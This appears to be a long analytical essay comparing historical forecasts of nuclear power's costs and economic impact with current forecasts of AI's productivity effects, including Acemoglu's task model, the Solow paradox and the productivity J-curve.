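The economists were mostly right where their forecasts can be checked. They correctly predicted that capital charges, not fuel, would make up most of the cost of atomic power. Fermilab (1987), an American physics laboratory, counted 341 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity in 1984 and valued them at $24 billion, about 0.6% of that year's US GDP of roughly $4 trillion. If atomic power had been a fifth cheaper than the alternative, the saving would have been worth only about 0.1% of GDP.

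The gain could have been larger than 0.6%, because electricity from uranium is a nearly perfect substitute for electricity from coal. Much cheaper reactors would have taken over most of the market, so the estimate should use the cost share of all electricity. The gain would still have been only a few per cent of GDP, which is useful but too small to be a turning point in human history.

This is a modest success for the method. The economists correctly predicted a small effect, but the baseline forecast that growth would continue on trend did about as well. They might also have been right with a worse theory, because costs never fell enough to test it. They did most clearly better than the people who forecast a revolution without considering how much was spent on power.

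### Acemoglu's forecast for AI

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) applies a version of Hulten's theorem to a task model. The model treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each done by labour or machines, whichever is cheaper. The gain in total factor productivity is then the share of tasks that AI affects, weighted by their value, times the average cost saving on those tasks.

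He built up each number from earlier estimates. A study of exposure, meaning the share of tasks that a technology could do or speed up, put AI's at 19.9% of the economy's tasks. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of these within ten years, a figure from research on computer vision. That left 4.6% of tasks. For the saving, he averaged the results of two experiments with early AI assistants and got 27% of labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the saving on total costs was about 14.4%. The result was

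4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years.

The working paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* gives this as an upper limit. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the limit at 0.71%, which matches the same calculation with a slightly higher labour share of 0.57. GDP would grow somewhat more than productivity, because firms invest more when their costs fall. MIT Sloan, the business school at Acemoglu's university, puts his estimate for GDP at closer to 1%.

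Acemoglu thought that even 0.66% might be too high, because the experiments tested easy tasks with clear measures of success, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that if firms automate the easy tasks first, returns will diminish as AI moves on to harder ones. As long as AI's abilities stay fixed, this is a good objection to assuming that early savings apply everywhere, but if AI improves quickly, tasks that are hard now may become easy within two years.

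### Replies with larger inputs

Other forecasters expect much larger gains. Goldman Sachs, for example, predicted that AI would raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, a forecast that MIT Sloan contrasts with Acemoglu's. The two forecasts cover different economies, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. Under the simple rule, if savings averaged 14.4%, AI would have to take on almost half of all tasks to produce a 7% gain. If AI took on only Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, the gain would fall short of 7% even if AI did them at no cost.

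The most direct reply keeps Acemoglu's method and changes his numbers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) reported experiments in which translators used AI models trained with different amounts of computing power. It used the results to estimate how much better models would raise the 27% saving, assuming they would help with other tasks in the same proportion as with translation. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extended the experiments to consulting, data analysis and management. It projected an average productivity boost of 175.1% over the decade and multiplied this by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% to get a gain of about 20%.

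That is 30 times Acemoglu's figure, and much of the difference comes from two questionable steps. The calculation assumes that firms will use AI for every exposed task, whereas Acemoglu allowed for tasks where that would be unprofitable. It also treats a 175% productivity boost as a 175% cost saving, though no saving can exceed 100%. Someone who produces 175% more per hour needs 36% of the old time for each piece of work, so the saving is 64%.

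The table changes one input at a time. Its middle column gives the saving as a share of the total cost of the affected tasks.

| Calculation | Share of tasks | Saving on those tasks | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Acemoglu's saving on all exposed tasks | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| *Scaling Laws* (2025) | 19.9% | 99.8% | 19.9% |
| *Scaling Laws* (2025), with the boost converted to a saving | 19.9% | 36.3% | 7.2% |
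| The same, on Acemoglu's share of tasks | 4.6% | 36.3% | 1.7% |

With the conversion corrected, the 2025 paper's inputs give a gain close to Goldman Sachs's 7%. The dispute is then mostly about how many tasks firms will hand over to AI, which matters about twice as much here as the size of the saving. Hulten's theorem can't be used to estimate how many tasks that will be.

### The inputs against the evidence of 2026

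Acemoglu's forecast runs to about 2034, so it is too early to score the result, but his inputs already look low.

Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks looks the most doubtful. He expected 4.6% after ten years, but people were using AI's help for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, according to the figures in Todd's review of AI forecasts. If each of those tasks had saved 14.4%, the gain would already be 0.8%. The two percentages measure slightly different things, since someone who asks a chatbot to check a paragraph has used AI without saving much. But it would be surprising if use stopped growing now. The 19.9% is also out of date. It comes from a 2023 study, and by April 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three hours.

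The 27% saving comes from assistants that are now several generations old. The later experiments suggest that better models save more time, though the 175.1% figure is a projection for the middle of the decade. Experiments also tend to measure tasks that suit AI, and time saved on a task does not always become output. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* cites research that found higher productivity among German firms that use AI, but this may be because productive firms adopt it sooner. The evidence supports a saving above 27% on tasks that suit AI, but does not show what the average will be across the economy.

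The labour share is the safest input because it normally changes slowly. That could stop being true if AI became able to do most paid work.

GDP statistics show no large effect of AI so far, but this can't settle the dispute. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Acemoglu's forecast at about 0.06% of extra productivity growth a year. Ordinary fluctuations would hide an effect several times as large. His estimate is best read as what AI would add if its abilities stayed close to their 2023 level, which they have not done.

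### When the cost share changes

The rule uses today's cost share, but a large fall in price can change that share. When σ is below 1, the share shrinks, which produces the limits in the first table. When σ is above 1, buyers increase their use of the input so much that its share grows, and there is no limit.

Suppose an input has a 2% share of costs, σ is 2 and the input's price falls by 90%. The simple rule, which multiplies the original share by the price fall, gives an output gain of about 1.8%. The full formula gives 18%, and the input's share rises to 17%. If the price falls by 99%, the simple rule gives a gain of about 2%, but under the full formula output almost triples and the share reaches 67%. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with computers, whose share of business investment grew as their prices fell sharply.

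Whether AI will behave in this way depends on how well it can replace other inputs. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to meet clients and wait for court dates. If drafting is 20% of the cost of a case, halving its cost saves 10%, and making it free saves only 20%, because the cost of meetings and hearings remains. But if AI can also meet the clients, σ between AI and the lawyer is high, and the 20% limit no longer applies. The value of σ therefore changes as AI gains new abilities, since each one removes some of the bottlenecks.

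New uses cause a different problem, because they have no cost share before the price falls. DuBridge suggested in 1947 that reactors could power submarines that rarely needed to refuel, and he passed on a colleague's idea of using a reactor to distil a million gallons of seawater a day for southern California. Nobody was spending money on atomic submarines at the time, so a calculation from cost shares would have given them no value. Navies later built them, but they added little to national income. New uses mattered much more in computing, since most of what people now do with computers would have been too expensive to consider in 1950.

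Acemoglu's framework includes new tasks, but his estimate covers only automation and AI's help with existing work. If new tasks prove valuable, his figure will be too low even if all of its inputs are right. The 2025 *Scaling Laws* paper has the same gap because it assumes that the economy's tasks stay fixed. Research is the most important case, because AI that finds better materials or designs better AI could raise growth year after year, whereas the share rule allows for only a single rise in output.

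Hulten's theorem also assumes that markets work well enough for prices to reflect costs. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) proves that, in its model of firms that supply one another, the theorem can fail once firms have to pay interest on debt. Monopoly can have a similar effect, because when a supplier charges far more than its product costs to make, its sales are a poor guide to how many resources an improvement would free. These distortions can matter a good deal for a particular industry, but they are unlikely to turn a 1% gain into a 20% one, whereas an error in the share of tasks easily can.

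## Forecasts of nuclear costs, reactor building and government response

A cost-share calculation requires forecasts of a new price and an amount of use. American officials forecast both for nuclear power in the 1960s and early 1970s. They expected about 1,000 gigawatts of reactors by 2000 (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor), but the country had only about 100. The forecasts failed because their inputs were wrong. The theory behind them, that utilities buy whichever plant makes the cheapest electricity, described utilities' behavior well. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors while reactors looked cheap and stopped when they proved expensive.

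### How officials arrived at 1,000 gigawatts

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the federal agency that promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. To forecast how many reactors utilities would build, its analysts had to estimate how fast electricity use would grow, what a reactor would cost, how much that cost would fall with experience, and what share of plants would therefore be nuclear.

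Forecasters assumed that electricity demand would keep growing as it had in the recent past. American generating capacity grew from 102 gigawatts in 1955 to 480 in 1975, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, a paper for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Goodman and Krymm recalled a "firm belief" that electricity use in industrial countries would keep growing by 7 to 8% a year for the rest of the century, fast enough to double about every ten years.

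The cost estimates were optimistic too. In *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), a report to President Kennedy, the Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to be competitive by 1968 wherever fuel was expensive. That seemed right in December 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered a reactor from General Electric at a fixed price because it expected the plant to be cheaper than coal. Utilities ordered 75 reactors within four years (Holl, Anders and Buck 1986, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*). In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, estimated that a reactor would cost $116 per kilowatt and a coal plant $117.

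Those prices were a poor guide to what reactors cost to build. In a review of 1967, the magazine Resources reported that General Electric had admitted its early deals to win customers were hurting its earnings. The company had also stopped offering complete plants at a firm price. The Tennessee Valley Authority's estimate of the cost of nuclear electricity had risen by 15% in a year, which left it level with coal.

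The AEC nevertheless expected reactors to get cheaper. Utilities also ordered much bigger reactors, hoping to lower the cost per kilowatt. The reactors running in 1967 averaged about 175 megawatts, while those in the latest plans averaged nearly 900.

Goodman and Krymm collected successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The last row adds the outcome.

| Year of forecast | Nuclear capacity in 1980 (gigawatts) |
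|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 |
| 1964 | 75 |
| 1966 | 95 |
| 1967 | 145 |
| 1971 | 151 |
| 1972 | 132 |
| 1974 | 102 |
| Outcome | About 52 |

The oldest forecast was the most accurate. Later forecasters had more information, but much of it came from utilities' order books, which reflected the same optimism about costs and demand.

In December 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected US nuclear capacity to reach between 850 and 1,400 gigawatts by 2000. Its successor agency cut the low end of that range to 625 the next year, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Marvel and May, in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, give the actual figure as 98. They also cite a government forecast that the country would add almost 700 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in the 1990s, when capacity fell slightly.

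Two assumptions roughly reproduce the forecast. If total capacity grew from 480 gigawatts by 7% a year for 25 years, it would reach about 2,600 gigawatts. If 40% of that were nuclear, the share that Goodman and Krymm expected for the world, nuclear capacity would be a little over 1,000 gigawatts. In 2000 the United States had a total capacity of about 810 gigawatts, 12% of it nuclear. The forecast was therefore more than ten times too high, because the assumed total was too high by a factor of 3.2 and the assumed nuclear share by a factor of 3.3.

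### Energy demand

Most energy forecasters of the time overestimated demand. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared long-range forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with actual use, which was 103 exajoules. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules because its makers assumed that energy use would keep rising in step with GDP. In 1975, one of them lowered the figure to 172 exajoules, still far too high.

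The embargo explains only part of this. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson published a forecast based on statistical relationships between energy use, prices and income. They knew about the embargo, and the oil and electricity prices they assumed for 2000 were about right. But their forecast of energy use that year, 168 exajoules, was more than 60% too high. Other researchers later found that models of this type gave the right answer only with prices several times higher than the real ones.

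The models were flawed because they could not represent inventions prompted by high prices. After the oil shocks, engineers designed more efficient cars, refrigerators and buildings, and governments required some of these improvements. Goodman and Krymm had warned in 1975 that economists had measured buyers' responses only to fairly small price changes, so the measurements offered little guidance after the price of oil quadrupled.

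A forecast can look more accurate than it was because its errors cancel out or because it is checked too early. A 1963 study was almost exactly right about energy use in 1980, but only because it was too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s. In the 1950s the United Nations forecast world electricity demand. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that this forecast was 7% too low for 1975 and almost 49% too high for 2000, so anyone who checked it in 1975 would have trusted it too much.

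An older and more modest forecast did better. In 1957, Tybout assumed that American energy use would grow by 2.5 to 3.5% a year. His lowest rate gives about 116 exajoules in 2000, only 13% above actual use. The official forecasters of the early 1970s had 15 more years of data, but those years included an unusual boom, which they assumed would continue.

Craig and colleagues also describe a successful forecast from the 1970s, when analysts at the California Energy Commission asked what people used electricity for. Nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so electricity use for cooling had little room to grow, and the analysts correctly expected demand growth to slow. Counting uses this way can reveal limits that don't show up in past trends.

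### Why reactors cost so much more than expected

The best record of the cost overruns is the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), which covers 75 American plants. The costs below are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt and exclude interest.

| Construction began | First estimate | Final cost | Overrun | Expected months to build | Actual months |
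|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 109% | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 194% | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 248% | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 218% | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 281% | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 169% | 74 | 112 |

On average, the plants cost about three times the first estimate. Utilities raised their estimates as costs rose, but the estimates were still too low when plants were 90% complete. The real overruns were probably worse, because the sample leaves out plants that were far behind schedule or abandoned.

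Construction makes up roughly 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so tripling the construction cost raises the total by about 140%. As the Cowles economists had predicted, whether atomic power was economical depended on capital charges, so the forecast relied heavily on the input that utilities estimated least accurately.

Many people blame regulation. The Energy Information Administration found that, with other factors held constant, costs rose by about 9% for each year that construction started later, presumably because builders faced more safety rules. But the industry also gained experience over the same years, so the statisticians could not separate the effect of experience from that of regulation. They also could not separate the effect of new rules from that of bad management, because a slow project runs into more rule changes and each change slows it further.

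Management did appear to matter. Utilities that ran their own construction paid about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, although more capable utilities may have been more likely to run their own. A plant 25% larger should have cost 12% less per kilowatt, but it took 18% longer to build, and that delay was associated with a 22% rise in cost.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, tested the assumption that experience makes reactors cheaper. Forecasters usually write the cost of a plant as

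*C* = *a* × *x*^(−*b*),

where *x* is the total capacity built so far and *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of *x* then cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*), called the learning rate. Published guidelines and forecasts for reactors use rates of 1 to 10%. For 107 American plants the researchers found a rate of −115%, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. They looked separately at four standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Experience itself probably didn't raise costs, since rules and wages changed over the same years, but any benefit from learning was too small to offset whatever did.

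Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase in reactor costs came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. By the end of the period, workers also installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. According to one set of interviews, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, or because crews got in each other's way.

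The containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor, became more expensive to build between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on site, and about another 30% to design changes, some of them made for safety. Most of the rest came from declining performance that no rule directly required. The shell accounts for only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, so these shares may not hold for the whole plant. Still, a forecaster in 1970 who had known every future safety rule would probably have underestimated the cost.

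Slower growth in demand reduced the number of reactors and may also have raised their cost. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, some utilities deliberately slowed construction as they ran short of money and grew unsure that demand would keep rising.

The American experience was not universal. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that costs fell in France when one firm built the same model repeatedly, and stayed stable in Japan from 1980 to 2011. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which covers 349 reactors in seven countries, also treats the American experience as only one part of the history of reactor costs. Costs differed between countries that built similar reactors, so an engineering estimate of the reactor alone could not have been enough to predict what it would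 cost.

### A more cautious forecast

Sam Schurr, who co-wrote the Cowles study, was more cautious in 1960. According to Resources, he and his colleagues thought atomic electricity was unlikely to be economic on any large scale in the United States by 1975. They treated atomic energy as a substitute for other fuels in power stations, so it had to be cheaper than coal.

Schurr was somewhat too pessimistic. Reactors supplied about 5% of American electricity in 1974, according to NASA's *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors* (1974), and their operators reported saving customers more than $750 million that year. But oil had just quadrupled in price, and manufacturers had sold some of the early plants at a loss. Schurr was much closer than the AEC on whether reactors would be cheap to build.

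He also forecast only 15 years ahead, to 1975, because he saw no way to predict the chain of developments that a change in energy could set off. He noted that earlier changes had led to developments much larger than the change of fuel, as when coal made cheap iron possible and iron made railways possible. The AEC did make forecasts for 2000, and its largest errors were in those.

### Leaving out government and the public

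In its 1962 report, the AEC suggested that reactors could supply up to two-thirds of American electricity by 2000, though it called this estimate optimistic. It admitted in the covering letter that it had not considered how research might improve other sources of energy. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, objected that the report failed to look at nuclear power alongside the country's total energy supply and demand. Craig and colleagues think the AEC designed its 1962 demand forecast to sell reactors, an aim that would have given it little reason to consider who might try to stop them.

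Goodman and Krymm calculated in 1975 that nuclear fuel would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil. A reactor would save enough on fuel to repay its extra construction cost within three or four years. On cost alone, most countries should have made every new large, continuously running power station nuclear from 1980. Goodman and Krymm recognised that licensing, public attitudes and shortages of finance would prevent this, and said that nobody could yet quantify some of these obstacles.

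The forecasters expected the world to have 5,300 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000 if there were no obstacles specific to nuclear power, and 3,600 if there were. Actual capacity was about 350 gigawatts, so naming the obstacles had done little to help them estimate how large the effect would be. Five years after that first forecast, the IAEA was still forecasting 1,030 to 1,650 gigawatts for 2000.

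It is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to public opposition. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes a 1978 book by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who called public dislike and distrust the "principal cause" of nuclear power's decline. The blog's pro-nuclear author replies that they overlooked fossil fuel companies defending their markets. At times, lack of money mattered at least as much. The AEC issued 13 operating licences in ten months of 1974, just as utilities were running out of cash. By the 1980s, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described nuclear power as an option that no electric utility would seriously consider.

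Government support helped France build more of its forecast reactor capacity than the United States did. Global Chance, a French association, reports that official forecasters in 1973 overestimated France's electricity demand in 2000 by about 75%, and that their successors expected the country to have 158 gigawatts of reactors by that year. France built about 63 gigawatts, or 40% of the forecast, while the United States built about 10% of its own forecast. The French government backed a single national programme, carried out by a state-owned utility. With that support, France built fewer reactors than forecast mainly because electricity demand was lower than expected.

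A forecaster who can't predict such choices can still show what depends on them. *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, compared how widely differing rates of nuclear growth would affect the country's energy system. A reader can learn more from several such results than from a single number based on an unstated political assumption.

### Forecasts of nuclear-armed states

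Forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons had a similar gap. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, Kennedy said he feared there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The reasoning started from countries' capacity to build a bomb. Many industrial countries had the physicists and the money, and civilian reactors would give more of them a source of plutonium.

By 1975 only seven countries had built a nuclear explosive, counting Israel, which has never confirmed it. Nine have nuclear weapons today. The estimate of countries' capacity to build a bomb was reasonable, since Sweden, West Germany and Japan could all have built one, but it was wrong to assume that most countries able to do so would.

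Several things held them back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, committed most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work. Suppliers restricted exports of sensitive equipment. Some governments, including Sweden's, decided that a bomb would not make them safer. Nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

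Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he said it would happen "unless we are successful" in controlling the weapons. His forecast was conditional on policy failing, and since policy partly succeeded, it counts as neither right nor wrong. Craig and colleagues point out that a forecast of trouble can fail because people acted on it.

### The matching inputs for AI

A forecast of AI's economic effects needs similar assumptions about the cost of computing, the supply of electricity and whether people will be allowed to use AI for a given job.

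Computing costs are probably easier to forecast than reactor costs, because factories make chips in large numbers and can improve the process as they go. But crews build data centres, power stations and transmission lines on site, the kind of work in which reactor costs grew fastest. Forecasters should therefore not assume that the whole cost of running AI will fall with the price of chips.

Governments can also change the price of computing. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A forecast based on a single world price for computing depends on such rules failing or disappearing.

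The nuclear record is a reason to distrust any forecast that assumes electricity demand will keep growing until 2050 at the rapid rate of the past few years. Engineers may find ways to run AI on much less power, as they did with refrigerators, but cheaper AI may lead people to use so much more of it that total demand still rises. The nuclear record doesn't show which effect will be larger.

Government permission is the least settled of the three. In the United States, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. In the European Union, duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants will not apply until December 2027 or later, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). China's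 planning agency has promised faster legislation and safety standards for AI, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026), but companies can't yet know everything the rules will require.

Many economic forecasts treat these questions as settled. Hanson, for example, assumes lightly regulated markets. The 2025 *Scaling Laws* paper counts every exposed task, including those in medicine and law, where governments may require a person to stay responsible. Acemoglu counts a smaller share of tasks, based on costs alone. These assumptions matter most for forecasts of total output or employment, and least for tasks that firms can already legally hand to AI, such as most commercial translation.

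For example, if laws kept AI out of a quarter of the exposed tasks, weighted by value, the corrected *Scaling Laws* gain would fall from 7.2% to 5.4%. If governments banned the most capable models, the gain could fall much further. If they instead subsidised AI as they once subsidised reactors, firms might adopt it sooner than costs alone would suggest.

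## Forecasts of when productivity gains arrive

A technology that is cheap and legal can still take decades to raise output. Economic theory is little help in predicting how long, because supply and demand analysis gives the same end point whether buyers and sellers take two years or forty to adjust to a new price. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure that cheaper computing will raise output per worker without knowing whether this will happen by 2030 or 2050.

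### From invention to measured gain

Before an insurer that could use AI to settle claims shows a gain in measured productivity, the price of AI first has to fall below the cost of the clerks' time, and managers then have to trust the software enough to buy it. If the firm keeps its records in five incompatible databases, it also needs complementary investment, which is spending on other things that make a technology useful, such as clean data and training. It then has to reorganise, because faster clerks won't settle claims any sooner if each claim still waits a week for a supervisor's signature. Finally, statisticians have to detect the improvement. If customers get their money in a day instead of a month but pay the same premium, measured output may hardly change.

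Economists can partly forecast the first two steps, since firms usually adopt a technology sooner when it saves them more. The later steps depend on habits, contracts and the age of a firm's equipment. If the five steps happen one after another and each takes two to eight years, the whole process takes 10 to 40 years.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

By the late 1980s American firms had been buying computers for more than 30 years, yet productivity was growing more slowly than before. According to *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998), labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1% a year after that, while growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. In a 1987 book review the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists have since called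 this the Solow paradox.

Some economists blamed the statistics, since banks and insurers use many computers and their output is poorly measured. Others thought firms were wasting money on failed projects and needless upgrades. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, argued in 1994 that only unrealistic expectations made this a puzzle, because computers were still too small a part of the country's capital to matter much.

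Their method applies the cost-share rule to growth, so an input's contribution to output growth is roughly its share of income times its own growth rate. In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew 17.5% a year, but hardware earned only 1.4% of business income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Some economists objected that computers earn higher returns than other equipment. Triplett reports that when Oliner and Sichel allowed for this, their estimate rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points.

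Real business investment in computers more than quadrupled after 1995, and Oliner and Sichel (2000) repeated the calculation in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*. The table gives their results for American business outside farming, with contributions in percentage points a year.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 3.13% | 2.82% | 4.90% |
| Contribution of all information technology | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
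| Hardware | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Software | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Communication equipment | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.43% | 1.61% | 2.66% |

Labour productivity growth rose by 1.05 percentage points between the last two periods. Oliner and Sichel attributed 0.46 points of this to workers having more information technology and 0.26 points to manufacturers getting better at making computers and the chips inside them. Together these explain about two-thirds of the rise.

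The same theory produced a small estimate in 1994 and a large one in 2000 because its inputs had changed. It explained past growth well, but a forecaster in 1994 could not have used it to predict the coming surge in investment. Anyone who had projected the early-1990s contribution forward would have been wrong by half within five years.

In 2000 Oliner and Sichel forecast that a sizable part of the boost would probably last for several more years. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thought much of it was the temporary effect of a booming economy. Oliner and Sichel were right for about four years. American labour productivity grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, and by about 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016.

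### The analogy with electric motors

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David answered Solow differently, arguing that the gains from computers would take time to appear. He compared computers with the electric motor, which had also taken decades to raise productivity.

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in the early 1880s. According to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of that decade. Electricity's share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it did not pass 50% until the 1920s, when manufacturing productivity also surged.

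Factory buildings caused part of the delay. A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned shafts and belts running through every floor, so owners stacked heavy machines close to it in strong multi-storey buildings. Replacing the engine with one electric motor changed little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them remove the shafts, build lighter factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. Few owners would knock down a sound factory to do this, so many waited for the old one to wear out.

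David thought American computerisation in the late 1980s had reached about the same stage as factory electrification at the start of the twentieth century. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that firms got from their durable equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. He named no year for the payoff, but if productivity surged about 20 years after electrification reached that stage, his comparison suggests that computers should have produced a surge from about 2008.

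The rise in productivity growth came more than a decade earlier, and by 2008 it was over. Yet the analogy looks much better if the count starts from the invention. The productivity surge from electricity came about 40 years after the first power stations, and the surge from computers came a little over 40 years after the first commercial computers. The analogy doesn't determine which starting point to use, so it could have supported a forecast of 1995 or of 2008.

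The analogy also suggested that the gains would last. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, saw signs that a phase of faster total factor productivity growth was coming. After electrification, by David's figures, total factor productivity kept growing at about 1.4% a year until the mid-1960s. But the computer boom lasted about ten years, and the slowdown that followed reached well beyond the United States. In slides for a 2022 talk, Syverson reported that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia, it fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%.

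David correctly predicted that productivity growth would rise, at a time when many people doubted that computers would ever raise measured productivity. For roughly the decade after 1995, his forecast was more accurate than the baseline assumption that growth would continue at the slow rate of the 15 years before 1990. But the baseline would have been close to the truth for most of the years since 2005.

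Triplett had doubted the comparison from the start because computing power became more than 2,000 times cheaper in its first 45 years, while electricity prices began to fall only in the fourth decade of electric power. Computers therefore replaced mechanical calculators almost at once, whereas water-powered mills ran for decades alongside electric ones. Triplett also argued that firms computerise their most valuable tasks first, so each further fall in price brings in less valuable uses. If so, the gains should shrink over time, whereas in David's account they should grow as firms reorganise. David's account fits the late 1990s better, and Triplett's fits the years after 2004 better.

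### Investment that statisticians don't count

Another explanation is that the statistics record the gains and costs of a new technology at the wrong time. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the fact that firms spend heavily on things such as training and new ways of working, which national accounts mostly don't record as investment.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make $10 million of goods a year. One year the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around a new technology, and sales fall to $9 million. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity, because the same workers and machines produced less. But the redesign is also output, and if it is worth the $1 million of goods the ten workers would otherwise have made, productivity has not changed.

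The next year all 100 go back to making goods, and the redesign lifts sales to $10.4 million. Statisticians now record productivity 4% above its starting level. Suppose the new way of working will soon be out of date, so it must earn 30% a year to be worth what it cost. Then $300,000 of the extra sales is the return on last year's investment, and only $100,000 is a true gain in total factor productivity.

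| | Sales | Uncounted investment | Official productivity, compared with the start | Productivity with the investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | None | – | – |
| During the redesign | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 10% lower | Unchanged |
| Afterwards | $10.4 million | None | 4% higher | 1% higher |

Officially measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. The measurements understate growth while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment pays off.

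For the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment tied to software, hardware and research would put total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. This implies that official figures missed about 0.3 points of growth a year between those dates. Labour productivity growth slowed by about 1.5 points after 2004, so hidden investment explains perhaps a fifth of the slowdown, or less if official figures also missed some growth during the earlier boom.

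Michael Kiley, another Federal Reserve economist, had earlier proposed a more extreme version of this idea. He assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work, and calculated that they had reduced growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year since the mid-1970s. He expected them to help growth only once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel replied that mature computer systems also need constant support, so the costs would not fall as he expected. Investment in computers did slump after 2000, and productivity grew quickly for a few more years, as Kiley's model implies, but then its growth slowed.

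The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology just because productivity hasn't risen yet. It is much less useful for predicting when gains will arrive, since productivity would be weak both in the dip before a large gain and if the technology didn't work very well. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs separate evidence that firms are building something valuable. One possible source is share prices, which should rise if investors think a firm's new ways of working will increase its profits.

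### AI in software development

The best evidence on AI and output comes from programmers, because they took up AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. The first AI tools suggested the next few lines of code. In randomised trials with 4,867 developers, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* found that these tools raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a wide margin of error. Later tools, called agents, write and change whole programs.

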